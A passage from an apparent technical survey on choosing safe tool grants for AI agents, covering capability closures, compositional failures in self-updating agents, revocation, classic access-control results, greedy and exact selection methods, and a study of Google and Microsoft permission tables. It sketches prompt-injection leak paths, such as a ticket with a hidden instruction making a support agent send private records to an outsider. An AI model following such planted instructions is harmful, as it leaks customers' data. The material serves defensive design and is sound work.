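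Spera shows how to check a new rule without recomputing the closure from scratch. If the agent can't yet reach everything on the rule's left side, the closure stays the same. If it can, the deployer adds the rule's result and continues the calculation from there. But a rule that has no effect now may take effect after the next grant, so the deployer has to keep it for later checks.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, tested how separate updates interact in agents that revise their own memory, prompts, skills and tools as they gain experience. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group that may access the stored bank accounts, and another adds a new account to memory. Each update is acceptable alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

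For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair as a failure only if the agent was safe with neither update and with each one alone, remained useful with each one alone, and became unsafe with both. They found 43 such failures: 22 among 157 eligible pairs in AgentDojo's banking tasks, 2 among 11 in Agent-SafetyBench, and 19 among 1,243 in Agent Security Bench.

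Checking updates in pairs wasn't enough either. Zhang and colleagues found 18 sets of three updates in which each update and each pair was safe, but all three together were unsafe. Fifteen came from 138 eligible sets in AgentDojo and three from 578 in Agent Security Bench. These results show that such failures can happen without an attacker writing the updates. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the experiments used only one model, Qwen3-32B, and the failure rates differ greatly between benchmarks.

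Testing every combination after each update quickly becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks a combination only when the agent is about to use it. The monitor checked 20.1% to 33.6% of the agent's proposed actions and reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% on each benchmark.

### Revocation and memory

The order of grants also matters when the deployer withdraws a tool, because the agent still has what it has read. Suppose the support desk's agent uses `file_read` to read some customer records. The deployer then withdraws `file_read` and grants `ticket_read` and `reply_send`:

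| Step | Tools held | In the agent's memory | Closure of the tools alone | Closure of tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads records | `file_read` | Private records | Safe | Safe |
| Deployer withdraws `file_read` | None | Private records | Safe | Safe |
| Deployer grants `ticket_read` | `ticket_read` | Private records | Safe | Safe |
| Deployer grants `reply_send` | `ticket_read`, `reply_send` | Private records | Safe | Leak reachable |

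Each set of tools the agent holds at one time is safe, yet a ticket with a hidden instruction can make the agent send a record to an outsider. The subset argument doesn't apply because the final grant set no longer contains `file_read`. The deployer can address this by computing the closure of the current tools together with everything the agent has already obtained. Spera's model allows this because a capability remains available once the agent has reached it, so the deployer only has to include the private record in the starting set.

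*ToolGuardian* (2026) describes security rules that take account of an agent's earlier calls in this way. In its tests, checking a single call was fairly easy compared with catching dangerous combinations of calls. Without the rules connecting sources of data to places where data can leave, the system still judged single calls correctly but failed to block some harmful combinations.

Financial firms faced a similar problem long before AI agents. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a policy for analysts who advise several companies. It groups competing companies into a "conflict of interest class", and an analyst may see confidential data from only one company in each class. As at the support desk, an early choice determines what the analyst may have later. A new analyst can choose freely between two oil companies, but after reading one company's data, they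 can never read the other's. They may still read a bank's data, because the bank is in a different class.

The computer therefore has to record what each analyst has already read. Brewer and Nash consider a case where one analyst falls ill and a colleague has to take over a client. A manager shouldn't just replace the colleague's permission for one dataset with permission for a competitor's, because a colleague who has already read the first dataset will still know its contents. Replacing `file_read` with `ticket_read` and `reply_send` is the same mistake if the agent has already read the records.

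The policy also limits writing. Otherwise, an analyst who can read an oil company's data and a bank's data could copy the oil company's data into the bank's files, where a colleague who works for a rival oil company could read it. An analyst may therefore write to a company's dataset only if they can't read unsanitised data from any other company. A support desk could adapt this by letting an agent that has read one customer's record send messages only to that customer.

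However, the Chinese Wall can't represent every danger at the support desk. It forbids an analyst from holding two datasets in the same class, so it covers only conflicts between pairs. To block the path through `ticket_read`, `file_read` and `reply_send`, the deployer would have to forbid a safe pair of tools, as Noyan's ban does.

### Agents that can pass on rights

Spera's calculation always ends because the rules can only add capabilities, and there is a finite number to add. If agents can create other agents and give them rights, that number may keep growing. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studied this problem for users and programs on shared computers.

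The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman model represents permissions as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks whether certain rights are present, and if so, it can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another subject the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that didn't have it before.

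Harrison and colleagues count this as a leak even if the same command deletes the right immediately. A program with temporary permission to read a file could copy its contents before losing the permission. They also advise leaving trusted subjects out of the test, because otherwise an owner's ability to share a file would count as a danger. The support desk's rules treat the reviewer of `reply_draft` as a trusted subject too.

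They proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system of this kind. The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with an unlimited tape. Each tape cell becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell. Each subject has a right over itself that represents the symbol on its cell, and the subject for the cell being read has another that represents the machine's state. Each move becomes a command, which creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape. A particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so none can decide safety for every such table.

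Some systems can still be checked despite this result. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, but considered such systems too limited to be realistic. Safety is also decidable without commands that create subjects or objects, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed can grow exponentially. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, describes a more specific system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also from 1976, in which safety can be checked in time proportional to the system's size.

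In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the original proof of how hard the one-operation systems are to check. The proof wrongly treated these systems as monotonic, as if commands that remove rights could be ignored when looking for a leak.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that can run any program. The proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the harmless program finishes, which no algorithm can predict in every case. If the agent's memory and running time have fixed limits, deciding whether it is safe is possible but PSPACE-complete.

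This rules out a perfect test for all agents, but not a cautious test that rejects some safe agents. The support desk's five tools don't let the agent write programs, create other agents or pass on rights, so Spera's closure is enough if the deployer's rules are complete. If the deployer added a tool that runs code, they could assume that it gives the agent every capability its isolated environment permits. If that environment let the agent read the customer records and reach the internet, the tool would be unsafe by itself, regardless of the order in which tools were granted.

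## When adding the best tool at each step goes wrong

A deployer who knows which grant sets are safe still has to choose one. The simplest method is greedy selection, which adds the tool with the best immediate gain at each step. It is fast, and for one class of problems it always comes reasonably close to the best choice. Choosing an agent's tools usually falls outside that class, because some tools are more useful together than separately and because safety rules out some combinations.

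### Greedy selection and its guarantee

Suppose the deployer may grant at most *k* tools, and *v(S)* is the value of the grant set *S*. Greedy selection has four steps:

1. Start with the empty set.
2. For each tool *t* outside the current set *S*, compute the gain *v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S)*.
3. Add the tool with the largest gain, breaking ties in any way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has *k* tools.

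To choose 5 tools out of 30, this method computes 140 gains, whereas there are 142,506 possible sets of five.

A theorem from 1978 guarantees that the result has at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of *k* tools. The theorem assumes that the empty set has zero value and that the limit on the number of tools is the only restriction. It also assumes that the value is monotone, so adding a tool never lowers it, and submodular, so it has diminishing returns. This means that if *A* is a subset of *B*, any tool outside *B* adds at least as much value to *A* as to *B*.

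To prove the guarantee, suppose greedy selection has reached value *g* and the best set of *k* tools has value *OPT*. Adding all the best set's tools to the current set would raise its value to at least *OPT*, because extra tools never lower it. By diminishing returns, the total gain is at most the sum of the gains from adding each tool separately now. At least one of those tools must therefore add (*OPT* − *g*)/*k* or more, and greedy selection picks a tool that is at least as good. Each step closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap, so after *k* steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)*ᵏ* of *OPT*, which is less than 1/*e*. Greedy selection is therefore guaranteed at least 75% of *OPT* when choosing two tools and about 70% when choosing three.

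A similar result holds when tools have different costs and the deployer has a budget. One method is to select tools greedily by gain per unit of cost, compare that set with the best single tool, and keep whichever is better. According to *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026), this achieves at least half of 1 − 1/*e*, or about 32%, of the best possible result. The paper uses the guarantees only as motivation and measures directly how close greedy selection comes to the best result.

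Without these conditions, greedy selection can perform arbitrarily badly. Bai and Bilmes (2018), in *Greed is Still Good*, note that people often use it anyway because it is simple and takes little computation.

### The error in Spera's greedy guarantee

Spera claims that the 63% guarantee applies to an agent acquiring capabilities, where the value is the number of capabilities in the closure, meaning everything the agent can eventually reach. Spera's own three-capability example, in which *u₁* and *u₂* together yield *f*, contradicts this claim. An agent with no capabilities gains one from *u₂*, which is *u₂* itself. An agent that already has *u₁* gains two, *u₂* and *f*. The gain from *u₂* is larger in the second case, so the value isn't submodular.

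The proof relies on a textbook theorem, which Spera cites as showing that the size of the closure has diminishing returns in every finite closure system. The three-capability example is a finite closure system without diminishing returns, so this general claim is false.

A slightly larger example, which is not in Spera's paper, shows how many capabilities this method can miss. Suppose tools *a* and *b* together unlock ten capabilities, but neither unlocks anything alone. Tools *c* and *d* each unlock one capability. The deployer may grant only two tools.

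| Grant set | Size of closure |
|---|---|
| *a* or *b* alone | 1 |
| *c* or *d* alone | 2 |
| *c* and *d* | 4 |
| *a* and *b* | 12 |

Greedy selection starts with *c* or *d*, because each adds two capabilities, while *a* and *b* each add only one. It then picks the other of *c* and *d*, which adds two more. It ends with 4 of a possible 12 capabilities, or 33%, whereas the theorem would have guaranteed 75% if it applied. If *a* and *b* together unlocked a thousand capabilities instead of ten, greedy selection would still end with 4.

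The guarantee does hold if every rule has only one capability on its left side. Each tool then unlocks a fixed collection of capabilities, and it adds less when the agent already has some of them. But in that case, as explained earlier, the union of two safe sets is always safe.

Spera's greedy guarantee and the paper's central result therefore can't both apply to the same system. Take two sets *A* and *B* that already contain everything the agent can reach from them. An equivalent definition of submodularity requires *v(A) + v(B) ≥ v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B)*. If the union unlocks nothing new, the two sides are equal, because each capability counts the same number of times on both. If the union unlocks even one new capability, the right side is larger and the condition fails. The union of two safe sets is unsafe exactly when it unlocks a new capability that is forbidden.

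Even a correct theorem about the size of the closure would help a deployer little, because Spera's count gives every capability the same weight, including forbidden ones, and the guarantee has no safety condition. Spera also claims in the abstract a 63% guarantee for a greedy defence against attackers who add new rules, but describes defences with such guarantees as an open problem in the section on future research.

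### Greedy selection at the support desk

At the support desk, the value is the share of tickets the agent resolves, and the deployer refuses any tool that would open an attack path. Each of the five tools has a gain of zero when added first, so greedy selection grants nothing if it stops when no tool raises that share.

It could instead break the tie at random and continue. The result then depends on the first tool:

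| First tool | What follows | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| `ticket_read` | `reply_send` gains 0.40, and `file_read` is then unsafe | 0.40 |
| `reply_send` | `ticket_read` gains 0.40, and `file_read` is then unsafe | 0.40 |
| `reply_draft` | `ticket_read` gains 0.35, then `file_read` gains 0.50 | 0.85 |
| `file_read` | Another tie, among `ticket_read`, `reply_send` and `reply_draft` | 0.85 or 0 |
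| `web_fetch` | `file_read` is unsafe from then on | 0.40 |

If the deployer picks among tied tools with equal probability, it reaches 0.85 in 1/3 of cases and 0.40 in 3/5 of cases. In the remaining 1/15, it grants `file_read` and then `reply_send`, which makes `ticket_read` unsafe and leaves the agent unable to resolve anything.

Choosing two tools at a time avoids the tie but still misses the best safe set. The best safe pair is `ticket_read` and `reply_send`, with a success rate of 0.40, less than half that of the best safe set. Adding `file_read` to this pair would be unsafe, and adding the other two tools would not raise the success rate, so the deployer stops there.

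The deployer's mistake was choosing `reply_send` over `reply_draft` for an immediate advantage of 0.05. With `reply_draft`, the deployer could have added `file_read` safely and gained another 0.50. A deployer cannot tell from a tool's gain which later tools it will make unsafe.

A deployer can detect the complementarity in advance by testing tools in pairs. For an agent that already has the tools in *A*, the interaction between tools *s* and *t* is *v(A ∪ {s, t}) − v(A ∪ {s}) − v(A ∪ {t}) + v(A)*. The value function *v* is submodular exactly when the interaction is never positive, whatever the pair and whatever *A*. For `file_read` and `reply_send`, with `ticket_read` already granted, the interaction is 0.90 − 0 − 0.40 + 0 = 0.50.

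### Removing tools from the full set

A deployer could also start with all five tools and remove some until the set is safe. The full set contains both of the support desk's attack paths. Since `file_read` is on both, removing it alone makes the set safe, and no other single removal does. But with the remaining four tools, the agent resolves only 40% of tickets. If the deployer instead removes two tools, `web_fetch` and `reply_send`, the agent resolves 85%. Removing as few tools as possible gives the largest safe set, but that set may not be the most useful.

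A better rule is to remove, at each step, the tool on a remaining attack path whose loss reduces success least. At the support desk, this removes `web_fetch` with no loss of success and then `reply_send` with a loss of 0.05, which leaves the best safe set. The rule can still fail. Suppose one tool forms a separate attack path with each of three others. If losing that tool reduces success by 0.2 and losing each of the others reduces it by 0.1, the rule removes the three others and reduces success by 0.3 in total. Removing the one tool would block all three paths and reduce success by only 0.2.

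Removing every tool that seems useless before dealing with the attack paths is also risky. With all five tools present, removing `reply_draft` doesn't lower the success rate because `reply_send` can replace it. If the deployer removes both `reply_draft` and `web_fetch` because they seem useless, the remaining three tools form an attack path, and the best way to break it leaves a success rate of 0.40.

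*Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) uses a related method to shorten an agent's list of tools. It leaves out one tool at a time with the others in place, scores that tool by the resulting loss, and keeps the *K* highest-scoring tools. The paper proves a bound on the error of this method, assuming that a tool's contribution doesn't change sharply as other tools are removed.

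The support desk does not meet this requirement. If the same method used success rates, the scores would be 0.90 for `ticket_read`, 0.50 for `file_read`, 0.05 for `reply_send` and 0 for the other two, so keeping the top two would leave `ticket_read` and `file_read`. Adding up the individual losses predicts a success rate of 0.85 for this pair, but its actual rate is 0 because the agent has lost both ways of replying. A deployer can look for such cases before relying on the scores by measuring how pairs of tools interact. According to the paper, each pair takes only four evaluations, so testing a sample of pairs is practical.

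### Safety as a restriction on choice

Greedy selection has guarantees under some restrictions besides a limit on number. The best known involve a matroid, a collection of permitted sets with three properties, which Bai and Bilmes list:

- The empty set is permitted.
- Every subset of a permitted set is permitted.
- If one permitted set is larger than another, the larger set has some member that the smaller one can add and still be permitted.

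The third property keeps early choices from ruling out too many later ones. A permitted set can always grow until it is as large as any other permitted set, so all maximal sets have the same size. When the value function is monotone and submodular and the permitted sets form a single matroid, greedy selection achieves at least half of the best possible value.

Safe grant sets always have the first two properties but can lack the third. The support desk's maximal safe sets have four, three and three tools, so its safe sets are not a matroid. For example, the three-tool set {`ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_draft`} lacks two of the tools in the four-tool set {`ticket_read`, `reply_send`, `reply_draft`, `web_fetch`}. Adding either `reply_send` or `web_fetch` to the three-tool set opens an attack path.

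A weaker guarantee holds if the restriction combines several matroids. For *p* matroids, Bai and Bilmes give a guarantee of 1/(*p* + 1) of the best value, again for a monotone submodular value. Each minimal unsafe set defines one matroid, in which a set is allowed if it lacks at least one member of the unsafe set. A grant set is safe when it is allowed in all these matroids. (Bai and Bilmes don't discuss attack paths, but the three properties are easy to verify here.) The support desk has two minimal unsafe sets, so if its success rate were submodular, the guarantee would be one third of the best rate. Each further minimal unsafe set weakens the guarantee, and with a thousand of them it would be close to zero.

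### Guarantees when tools are partly complementary

Some results allow limited complementarity. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) studies auctions in which bidders value combinations of items. Its greedy method goes through the items and gives each one to the bidder who would gain most from it. If every bidder has diminishing returns, the resulting division is worth at least half as much as the best one.

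They then let an item's gain grow as the bidder collects other items, to at most *a* times its earlier value. The guarantee becomes 1/(1 + *a*), so a limit of *a* = 3 gives a quarter of the best value. This result would suit a deployer who divides exclusive tools among several agents better than one who chooses tools for a single agent, and it does not account for safety. It also gives no guarantee for the support desk, because the gain from `file_read` rises there from 0 to 0.50, and no value of *a* allows a gain to grow from zero.

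Lehmann and colleagues also warn about complementarities that appear only after a bidder has some of the items. Suppose each of three tools resolves 40% of tickets, any two still resolve 40%, and all three resolve 60%. No combination is worth more than the sum of its parts, so the tools look like substitutes. But adding a second tool resolves no more tickets, while adding the third raises the share resolved by 20 percentage points.

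Bai and Bilmes split the value into two parts, *v = f + g*. The part *f* is submodular and represents substitutes. The part *g* is supermodular, which means that it has increasing returns, and represents complements. Two numbers between 0 and 1 measure how strongly the returns change. The first, κ_f, shows how much a tool's gain in *f* can shrink by the time the agent has every other tool. The second covers complements:

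κ^g = 1 − the smallest ratio, over all tools, of *g*'s value for the tool alone to its gain in *g* when added last

With a limit on the number of tools, greedy selection achieves at least (1/κ_f)(1 − *e*^(−(1 − κ^g)κ_f)) of the best value. When κ_f = 1, this guarantee is the familiar 63% if there is no complementarity (κ^g = 0), 39% if κ^g is 0.5, and zero if κ^g is 1. Bai and Bilmes also show that no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than 1 − κ^g in general, so the weak guarantee is mostly due to the problem, not greedy selection.

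Both numbers are quick to compute if the deployer knows *f* and *g*, but some monotone values, such as the support desk's success rate, can't be split in this way. Every tool alone is worth 0, so *f* is 0 for each tool and, because it has diminishing returns, for every set of tools. The whole success rate would then have to be supermodular, which it isn't, because the two reply tools are substitutes.

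Bai and Bilmes describe another approach that counts how many other tools can increase each tool's gain. The largest count is the supermodular degree, *d*. A modified greedy algorithm guarantees 1/(*p*(*d* + 1) + 1) of the best value under *p* matroids, but its running time can grow exponentially with *d*. At the support desk, three tools can increase the gain from `file_read`, so *d* = 3. With two matroids, the guarantee is one ninth of 0.85, or about 0.09, which is above zero but lower than a deployer could get by guessing.

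Starting from a small set that already works is more useful in practice. If the support desk begins with `ticket_read` and `reply_draft`, adding `file_read` always gains 0.50, adding `reply_send` always gains 0.05, and adding `web_fetch` always gains nothing. The complementarity is gone, and greedy selection adds `file_read` and reaches 0.85. If the desk begins with `ticket_read` and `reply_send`, adding `file_read` also gains 0.50 but is unsafe. The deployer therefore has to choose the starting set for safety as well as success.

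Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, used a simulation to measure how complementarity affects greedy selection. There were eight artificial agents with different skills to choose from, and each additional agent carried a penalty. Over 500 artificial tasks, greedy selection achieved 99.5% of the best possible value, while using all eight agents achieved 38.8%. Eslami then gave some pairs a bonus for working together. As the bonus grew, greedy selection fell from 99.6% to between 66% and 71% of the best value.

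Errors in measuring the value also made greedy selection less reliable. With the largest errors Eslami tested, it still achieved 79.2% of the best value, but the share of tasks in which it found the exact best set fell from 87.5% to 3.5%. The tests used invented value functions, with no real language models and no forbidden combinations, so these numbers can't predict how a real agent would perform. Eslami acknowledges that the original setting favoured greedy selection and that the paper's formal guarantees don't cover the method it tested.

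### Searching over whole sets

The support desk has only 32 grant sets, so a deployer could consider all of them. Computing a closure is far faster than running the agent on enough tickets to measure its success, so it makes sense to check safety first. The safety check leaves 22 sets. If extra tools never reduce success, the deployer needs to measure only the three maximal safe sets, since every other safe set lies inside one of them. The deployer can then remove any unnecessary tools from the most successful set.

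In practice, extra tools might distract the model and reduce its success. Eslami assumes such an effect in a simulation. A deployer who suspects it has to test smaller sets of tools too.

With many tools, the deployer needs a method that examines fewer sets. One option is lookahead, which tries every possible starting set of *q* tools and completes each one greedily. For *n* tools, the work grows as *n*^(*q*+1). Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) analysed this method for submodular values in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*. When choosing three tools, ordinary greedy selection guarantees 70% of the best possible set's value. Trying every first tool raises the guarantee to 83%, and trying every first pair raises it to 100%. They proved that no algorithm with the same amount of work can guarantee more.

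Lookahead finds the best set at the support desk if it tries each tool as the start, because starting with `reply_draft` leads to 0.85. Choosing the best pair failed earlier because it kept only one pair. Lookahead completes every start before comparing them, so it can choose one that scores lower at first. But the starts may have to be very large. If a task requires eight tools and is worth nothing with seven, adding a tool during greedy completion brings no gain until only one is missing, so lookahead has to try starts of seven tools.

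After greedy selection, the deployer can improve the set by swapping one tool for another whenever this raises success and keeps the set safe. No single swap improves {`ticket_read`, `reply_send`}. Replacing `reply_send` with `reply_draft` lowers success to 0.35, and every other swap leaves the agent unable to read tickets or reply. To reach 0.85, the deployer must remove `reply_send` and add both `reply_draft` and `file_read` at the same time. Considering larger changes like this finds more improvements, but the search takes longer. The deployer should make any changes before the agent runs, because withdrawing a tool doesn't remove what the agent has already read.

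Unlike swaps, branch and bound can prove that its answer is the best. It starts with all the tools and finds a minimal unsafe set among them. Every safe set must lack at least one member of that unsafe set, so the search creates a branch for each member, with that member removed. It repeats this in every branch until the remaining tools are safe. If extra tools never reduce success, no set further along a branch can have a higher success rate than the branch's current set. The search can therefore drop a branch when its current set has no higher success rate than a safe set already found.

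The support desk's search looks like this:

| Tools removed | Success of the remaining set | Safe? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | No | Branch on `web_fetch` and `file_read` |
| `web_fetch` | 0.90 | No | Branch on `ticket_read`, `file_read` and `reply_send` |
| `web_fetch`, `reply_send` | 0.85 | Yes | Keep as the best so far |
| `web_fetch`, `file_read` | 0.40 | Yes | Drop |
| `web_fetch`, `ticket_read` | 0 | Yes | Drop |
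| `file_read` | 0.40 | Yes | Drop |

The search considers 6 sets instead of 32 and proves that no safe set exceeds 0.85. It needs only one minimal unsafe set for each unsafe set it reaches, not a list of all minimal unsafe sets.

Integer programming turns the whole choice into equations and inequalities that standard software can solve. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a program for choosing an agent's components. A variable *z*ᵢ is 1 if the agent gets component *i* and 0 otherwise. The program maximises the sum of the chosen components' values within a budget. If components *i* and *j* are incompatible, it requires *z*ᵢ + *z*ⱼ ≤ 1. If *i* needs *j*, it requires *z*ᵢ ≤ *z*ⱼ.

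This program needs two changes for the support desk. It adds up separate values for each component, so it can't express a tool whose gain depends on the others, and it forbids only pairs. The deployer can instead give a value to each useful combination: 0.35 for `ticket_read` with `reply_draft`, 0.40 for `ticket_read` with `reply_send`, and 0.85 or 0.90 if the agent also has `file_read`. The program may count at most one combination, and only if the agent has all its tools. For safety, each minimal unsafe set of size *m* adds the requirement that the agent have at most *m* − 1 of its members:

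- *z*(`web_fetch`) + *z*(`file_read`) ≤ 1
- *z*(`ticket_read`) + *z*(`file_read`) + *z*(`reply_send`) ≤ 2

The deployer can add these safety requirements as they become necessary. The program first runs without them, with a tiny penalty per tool to keep useless tools out, and selects `ticket_read`, `file_read` and `reply_send`. The closure of this set contains a leak, so the deployer adds the second requirement and runs the program again. It now selects `ticket_read`, `file_read` and `reply_draft`, whose closure is safe. This must be the best safe set, because it is the best set even under fewer restrictions than the real problem has. *Maximizing Submodular Set Functions* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1981) applies the same idea to submodular values, generating constraints during the search, and also uses a form of branch and bound.

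Every method of searching for the best set of tools depends on accurate values for those tools. *Automated Composition of Agents* (2025) compared several ways of choosing an agent's tools, two of which treat the choice as filling a budget. On two sets of questions that required web searches, the offline budget method, which chose without trying the tools, picked a free search tool with severe usage limits. The online budget method, which could test the tools, picked a paid one that worked. A third method, based on retrieval, picked no search tool. The comparison left out greedy selection, which the paper suggests for future work.

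There may also be no single best set. Real permission tables can contain several minimal grants for the same task, each with different risks, as in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

### Why no method is fast in every case

All these search methods can take exponentially long. The following proof shows why a method that is fast in every case is unlikely, by translating satisfiability, a famously hard problem, into a choice of tools. The proof uses a standard technique and doesn't come from the papers above.

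A satisfiability problem has variables that can each be true or false, and several clauses such as "*x* is true or *y* is false". Solving it means deciding whether some assignment makes every clause true. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

The translation has four parts:

1. For each variable *x*, create two tools, one for "*x* is true" and one for "*x* is false".
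2. Add a rule that these two tools together yield a forbidden outcome.
3. For each clause, add a rule for each of its options. The option's tool yields a capability that represents the clause.
4. Add a rule that the capabilities for all the clauses together yield the goal.

If an assignment satisfies every clause, the deployer can grant the tools that match it. None of these tools contradict each other, so the set is safe, and each clause has at least one matching tool, so the agent reaches the goal. Conversely, any safe set that lets the agent reach the goal contains a tool for at least one option in every clause and never both tools for the same variable. The deployer can read a satisfying assignment from that set and give any remaining variables either value. A safe set that lets the agent reach the goal therefore exists exactly when the satisfiability problem has a solution.

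For example, take the clauses "*x* or *y* is true" and "*x* or *y* is false". The tool for "*x* is true" satisfies the first clause and the tool for "*x* is false" satisfies the second, but the deployer can't grant both. Granting "*x* is true" and "*y* is false" satisfies both clauses. This solution is easy to see with two variables, but when hundreds of variables are shared among clauses, each choice can rule out options for many other clauses.

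Finding a set of tools that is both safe and useful remains hard even though the attack paths in this translation are simple. Each path has two tools, and there is only one path per variable, so the deployer can list them all immediately. Checking a proposed set is also fast, because it requires computing only one closure.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. A method that always achieved even 1% of the best value would have to reach the goal whenever a safe set could, so it would solve satisfiability. So no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions.

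Many practical cases are still manageable. Twenty tools can be combined into about a million sets, and a computer can check a million small closures quickly. The translation also uses rules designed to be difficult, and the rules in a real deployment may not resemble them.

The result depends on the assumption that the deployer can grant tools but not other capabilities. In Spera's model, an agent can acquire any capability directly, including the goal itself. Spera proposes to decide whether the agent can reach a goal safely by searching through safe sets, of which there may be exponentially many. In that model, it would be enough to add the goal to what the agent already has, compute one closure, and check whether the result is safe. This works because the final closure of any safe route to the goal contains everything that adding the goal could unlock. But a deployer can't grant "every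 ticket answered" as if it were a tool, and has to find a set of tools that achieves it.

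## Permission tables at Google and Microsoft with no single smallest grant

Least privilege assumes that one of the grants sufficient for a task is smaller than all the others. Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University tested this in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. The assumption holds for nearly all the tasks Xu built from Google's tables but fails for about three in ten of those built from Microsoft's.

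### The tables and the tasks

Programs use Microsoft Graph to work with data in Microsoft's cloud services, such as mail, Teams and a company's user directory. Microsoft publishes a file with 22,305 bindings that link 919 permissions to endpoints, the addresses that accept particular kinds of request. Microsoft distinguishes delegated access, where a program acts on behalf of a signed-in user, from app-only access, where it acts under its own identity. Xu analyses app-only access, work accounts and personal accounts separately, because a permission granted in one mode doesn't apply in another.

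Google publishes a similar table for each of 517 interfaces, with 23,852 methods in total. A method is a single operation, such as deleting a dataset. Google's *Method* page for listing projects in BigQuery, its data analysis service, gives four scopes, any one of which is enough. Of the methods that need a scope, 46.0% accept more than one, and one method accepts 73.

The tables don't record what agents do at work, so Xu generated tasks from the tables' structure. A Google resource task consists of all the methods for one kind of object, provided there are 2 to 25 of them. Other Google tasks are random groups of 2, 3 or 5 methods from the same interface. A Graph task is a group of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses begin with the same two parts. Each task requires the agent to be able to call every operation in its group.

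### When one grant is smaller than another

Let *M(s)* be the set of operations that permission *s* authorises. A grant *F* may contain several permissions, and its footprint *A(F)* is the union of their operations. The grant is sufficient for a task that needs the set of operations *T* if *T ⊆ A(F)*. One grant is smaller than another if its footprint lies strictly inside the other's. A sufficient grant is minimal if no sufficient grant is smaller.

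In the support desk example, one task can have two minimal grants. Suppose the agent has to answer a ticket that requires a customer record, and either reply tool will do. {`ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_draft`} is sufficient, and so is {`ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_send`}. The agent needs every tool in whichever set it is given. Neither grant is smaller than the other, because one lets the agent write drafts and the other lets it send replies. The two grants form an antichain, a collection in which no grant's footprint contains another's. A task has a single smallest grant only when its antichain of minimal grants has one member.

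To find all the minimal grants, Xu starts with the list of permissions that authorise each operation. A sufficient grant must include at least one permission from every list, which makes it a "hitting set" of those lists. Microsoft's documentation provides a small example. A permission grant in Microsoft's directory is a record that lets one program use another service on a user's behalf. For work accounts, Microsoft lists two permissions for creating such a record, and Microsoft lists three for reading one:

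| Operation | Any one of these permissions is enough |
|---|---|
| Create a grant | `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, `Directory.ReadWrite.All` |
| Read a grant | `Directory.Read.All`, `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, `Directory.ReadWrite.All` |

`DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` and `Directory.ReadWrite.All` each appear in both rows, so either one alone covers both operations and is a minimal hitting set. There are no other minimal sets, because `Directory.Read.All` doesn't appear in the first row, and adding either of the other permissions to cover that row would make it unnecessary.

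Every permission in a minimal hitting set is needed, but the set can still authorise more than another hitting set. The last step therefore compares the sets' footprints, meaning what they authorise, and drops any set whose footprint is larger than another's. This finds every minimal footprint, because removing an unnecessary permission never enlarges a footprint. The number of hitting sets can grow exponentially, but Xu's search finished on every task.

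### How often there is no smallest grant

Xu found the following rates:

| Table and kind of task | Tasks | Share with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, app-only access | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, resource tasks | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random pairs of methods | 8,340 | 4.0% |
| Google, random groups of three | 8,340 | 3.7% |
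| Google, random groups of five | 8,340 | 3.4% |

The result for personal accounts is only indicative because it rests on so few tasks. For work accounts, the 95% confidence interval is 25.9–34.0%. Many tasks also share the same antichain, so the 147 work-account tasks with no smallest grant have only 51 distinct antichains, and Google's 90 resource tasks with no smallest grant have 24.

These rates describe tasks built from the tables, and deployed agents may encounter the problem more or less often. The rate also depends on what a table records. Xu tested 1,500 tasks from APIs.guru, a public catalogue of interface descriptions, and found a single smallest grant for every one. Those descriptions mostly record how a program logs in, so the alternatives they list give the program the same authority.

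The choice between minimal grants can greatly change the blast radius, which Xu measures as the number of operations a grant authorises. In the median Google antichain, the widest minimal grant authorises twice as many operations as the narrowest. For Graph's work accounts, the median ratio is 3.6, and 27.5% of antichains have a ratio above ten. An agent that edits a message in a Teams channel can hold a minimal grant that authorises 6 operations or one that authorises 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the choice is between 248 and 12,247 operations.

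### A BigQuery pair and a Graph pair

Xu's main Google example is reading the metadata of BigQuery projects. Xu found two minimal grants:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods authorised | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change state | 144 | 61 |
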